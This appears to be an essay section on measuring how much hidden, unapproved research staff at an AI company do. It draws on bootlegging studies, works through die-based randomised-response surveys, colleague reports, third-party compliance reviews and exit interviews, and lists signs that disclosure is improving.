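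Three quarters of the staff didn't respond. If none of them had an underground project, the true share was 11%, and if all of them did, it was 86%. Neither extreme is likely, but Ford funded the research and helped to collect the data, which may have discouraged people with underground projects from responding.

The length of the period matters too. Suppose about 45% of staff started at least one project over four years. The yearly share would be about 14% if a random group of staff did so each year, but close to 45% if the same people did so every year.

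*Path dependency in unplanned R&D* (Augsdörfer, 2004) gives much lower figures. Augsdörfer carried out 123 interviews at 57 companies in England, France and Germany, and generally tried to question both the head of R&D and a bootleg researcher. On average, 5% to 10% of the researchers in a laboratory were bootleggers, and bootlegging took up roughly 5% to 10% of working hours. He counted only secret, unauthorised research, a narrower category than either description of the Ford projects.

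Augsdörfer suspected that the true number of bootleggers was smaller still, because interviewees liked to show off, but heads of R&D can't count projects nobody has told them about. Augsdörfer chose the companies arbitrarily and warned that his tables gave only a rough picture.

Some of the work he found was meant to stay hidden. In certain laboratories, researchers spent much of their bootleg time on urgent favours for colleagues, often to cover up a mistake. An AI researcher who quietly repaired a colleague's faulty evaluation would be doing the same, and leaders might keep relying on the results it had already produced. De Jong and colleagues also found that people didn't actively spread their innovations unless they had set out to change company practices. A company therefore can't assume that it will eventually hear about everything.

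Masoudnia's interviewees also reported 189 bootleg projects over the previous two years, or about 3.4 each. They had completed 147 of these, which produced 81 innovations (55%). Of the 55 projects they chose to describe in detail, 39 (71%) led to innovations, so they seem to have picked their more successful ones.

The count of 189 measures how active these bootleggers were, if they remembered correctly, but not how many other people were bootlegging. Combining it with Augsdörfer's figures would probably overestimate the number of hidden projects, because Szwejczewski and Masoudnia describe the interviewees as serial bootleggers, who probably start more projects than a typical bootlegger. For a laboratory of 500 researchers, the combined figures give 25 to 50 bootleggers and between 86 and 172 hidden projects every two years.

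### An anonymous survey with a die

A company can get a better estimate by asking its own staff, if they can answer safely. The question should define hidden work and specify a time period, for example: "In the past six months, have you done any work for the company that took more than two days and that nobody who could approve or stop it knows about?" The company should ask about safety tests separately, with no minimum length, because they can be short.

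In a method that statisticians call *randomised response*, each person rolls a die in private before answering. Anyone who rolls a 1 answers yes and anyone who rolls a 6 answers no, whatever the truth. Everyone else answers truthfully. On average:

Share answering yes = 1/6 + 4/6 × true share

If 30% of 300 people answer yes, the estimate is (0.30 − 1/6) ÷ (4/6) = 20%. The table shows the expected answers from 300 people if 20% have hidden work.

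| | Rolled 1 | Rolled 2 to 5 | Rolled 6 | Total answering yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 people with hidden work | 10 yes | 40 yes | 10 no | 50 |
| 240 people without | 40 yes | 160 no | 40 no | 40 |

A manager who saw one person's yes couldn't tell whether that person had hidden work or had rolled a 1. In the table, 40 of the 90 people who answer yes have nothing to hide, while ten of the 210 who answer no have hidden work. A yes still raises the chance that the person has hidden work from 20% to 56%, so the company should not record names. Staff should use a real die, because engineers will reasonably suspect that software could log the roll.

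This protection makes the estimate less precise. The standard error of the 30% is √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 300), or 2.6 percentage points. Dividing by 4/6 gives the standard error of the estimate, 4.0 points, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 8 points, so the true share is probably between 12% and 28%. If everyone answered a direct question honestly, the margin would be 4.5 points. In a team of 30 people, the die method would have a margin of about 25 points, which is too wide to be useful.

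The method also depends on people following the rules. Someone with nothing to hide may not want to answer yes after rolling a 1. If ten of the 50 people who roll a 1 answer no instead, the estimate falls from 20% to 15%. People can also still boast, as Augsdörfer's interviewees did.

### Asking about colleagues

People may be more willing to report what others do than what they do themselves. In *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, a study of AI use at work, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) write that people's reports of their own use were up to 40% lower than their reports of others' use. They cite *Underreporting of AI use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026) for this, but that paper doesn't give that result.

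Ling, Kale and Imas surveyed 338 university students, not employees. About 60% said they used AI, a third lower than the 90% they reported for their peers. The paper also reports that surveys of AI use in the same setting can disagree by up to 40 percentage points.

The students and their peers belong to the same population, so the two numbers should roughly match. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use* reports that students in a second survey attributed the gap mainly to shame and fear of seeming incompetent. But students may also have overestimated their peers' use. Imas said in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* that students were asked to think of a representative friend. If 60% of students use AI, the typical friend uses it, and every student could truthfully say so.

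Asking employees about a typical colleague could lead to an underestimate of hidden research. If 20% of staff have a hidden project, the typical colleague has none. It would be better to ask each employee how many of the ten colleagues whose work they know best have one.

Surveys that ask whether people have ever seen something happen can also count the same case more than once, because several witnesses may report it. Grens reports in *Study: Scientists Witness Plagiarism Often* that, in a meta-analysis of surveys, about 30% of scientists had witnessed plagiarism but only 2% admitted to it. Both numbers could be accurate, because if 2% of scientists plagiarise and each scientist would notice it in any of 18 colleagues, about 30% will have seen a case. The researchers thought that reports about others probably overestimate misconduct and that self-reports underestimate it.

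Colleagues can report bootlegging reasonably well because they often know about projects that senior managers don't. They will miss work that one person does alone, which may include many safety tests, and work that people hide well. Some of the 19 workers whom Xia et al. interviewed saw removing the signs of AI use as a mark of expertise. One used an AI tool to fix a colleague's spreadsheet and let her credit the fix to his own brilliance.

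### Outside reviewers and exit interviews

An outside interviewer can ask what a project was and why the employee kept quiet, which isn't possible in a yes-or-no survey. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses reviews in which an independent organisation checks whether an AI company follows its own safety framework. It notes that employees may tell reviewers about problems they haven't shared with upper management.

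Employees may still censor themselves for reasons such as fear of retaliation. Shared rewards, possibly including a successful model launch, can also encourage a group to stay silent. Some may worry that talking to an outsider would breach a confidentiality agreement.

Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys, private interviews that staff can trust to be anonymous, and strong protection for whistleblowers. They also want management to explain what confidentiality agreements cover and what staff should share with reviewers. They suggest bonuses for compliance and penalties for breaches as well, but these could backfire here by giving staff a reason to hide an unapproved test.

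To make the interviews credibly anonymous, the reviewer should choose people from the full staff list and interview enough of them that no one can infer anything from an invitation. The reviewer should then report only totals, and leave out any group small enough to identify someone. Even then, the interviews won't reliably show how common hidden work is if people who have some decline to take part.

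The choice of reviewer also matters. Homewood and colleagues rate evaluation organisations such as METR highly for AI expertise, but say these organisations have no experience of compliance reviews. Law firms are skilled interviewers but probably know too little about advanced AI to recognise an important test when an employee mentions one. A joint team could cover both gaps. Any reviewer who hopes the company will hire them again has a reason to be lenient.

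Exit interviews are cheaper, and a departing employee no longer has to fear a bad performance review. But that employee may still need a reference, own shares in the company or have signed an agreement not to criticise it. Someone leaving to start a business around a hidden idea has a strong reason not to mention it. People who leave also differ from those who stay, so exit interviews are useful for finding particular projects and obstacles, but not for estimating what percentage of work stays hidden.

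### Signs that disclosure is improving

Four signs together would suggest that staff are disclosing more readily. Each has another possible explanation, so a company shouldn't rely on one alone.

| Sign | Another possible explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Staff disclose projects at an earlier stage | They have given up on projects that take longer |
| Staff report more evaluations that found no problem | They are running more tests, or holding back the ones that found problems |
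| Leaders reply faster | They are refusing projects without reading about them |
| The gap between anonymous and open answers shrinks | Staff no longer trust the anonymous survey |

A company can roughly compare the stage at which its staff disclose projects with Masoudnia's finding that 23 of 49 projects were disclosed at proof of concept, though its own earlier records would be a better baseline. Selective reporting can favor either problems or clean results, so the company should track both. Faster replies reflect how leaders behave, but they also give staff a reason to expect an answer.

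The company can measure the gap by asking two random groups the same question, with one group using the die and the other answering under their own names. If the die survey gives 20% and 8% of the second group say yes, the 12-point gap is an estimate of the share of people who would hide their work if asked directly. With 300 people in each group, the margin of error on that estimate is about 8 points.

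Suppose the company then dismisses someone over a secret experiment. A year later the die survey gives 10% and the open survey 4%, so the gap has halved to 6 points. Staff may be hiding less work, but if they are also disclosing projects later and have stopped reporting clean results, it is more likely that they have become afraid to answer either survey honestly. The change could also be chance, since the margin of error on the change in the gap is about 11 points.
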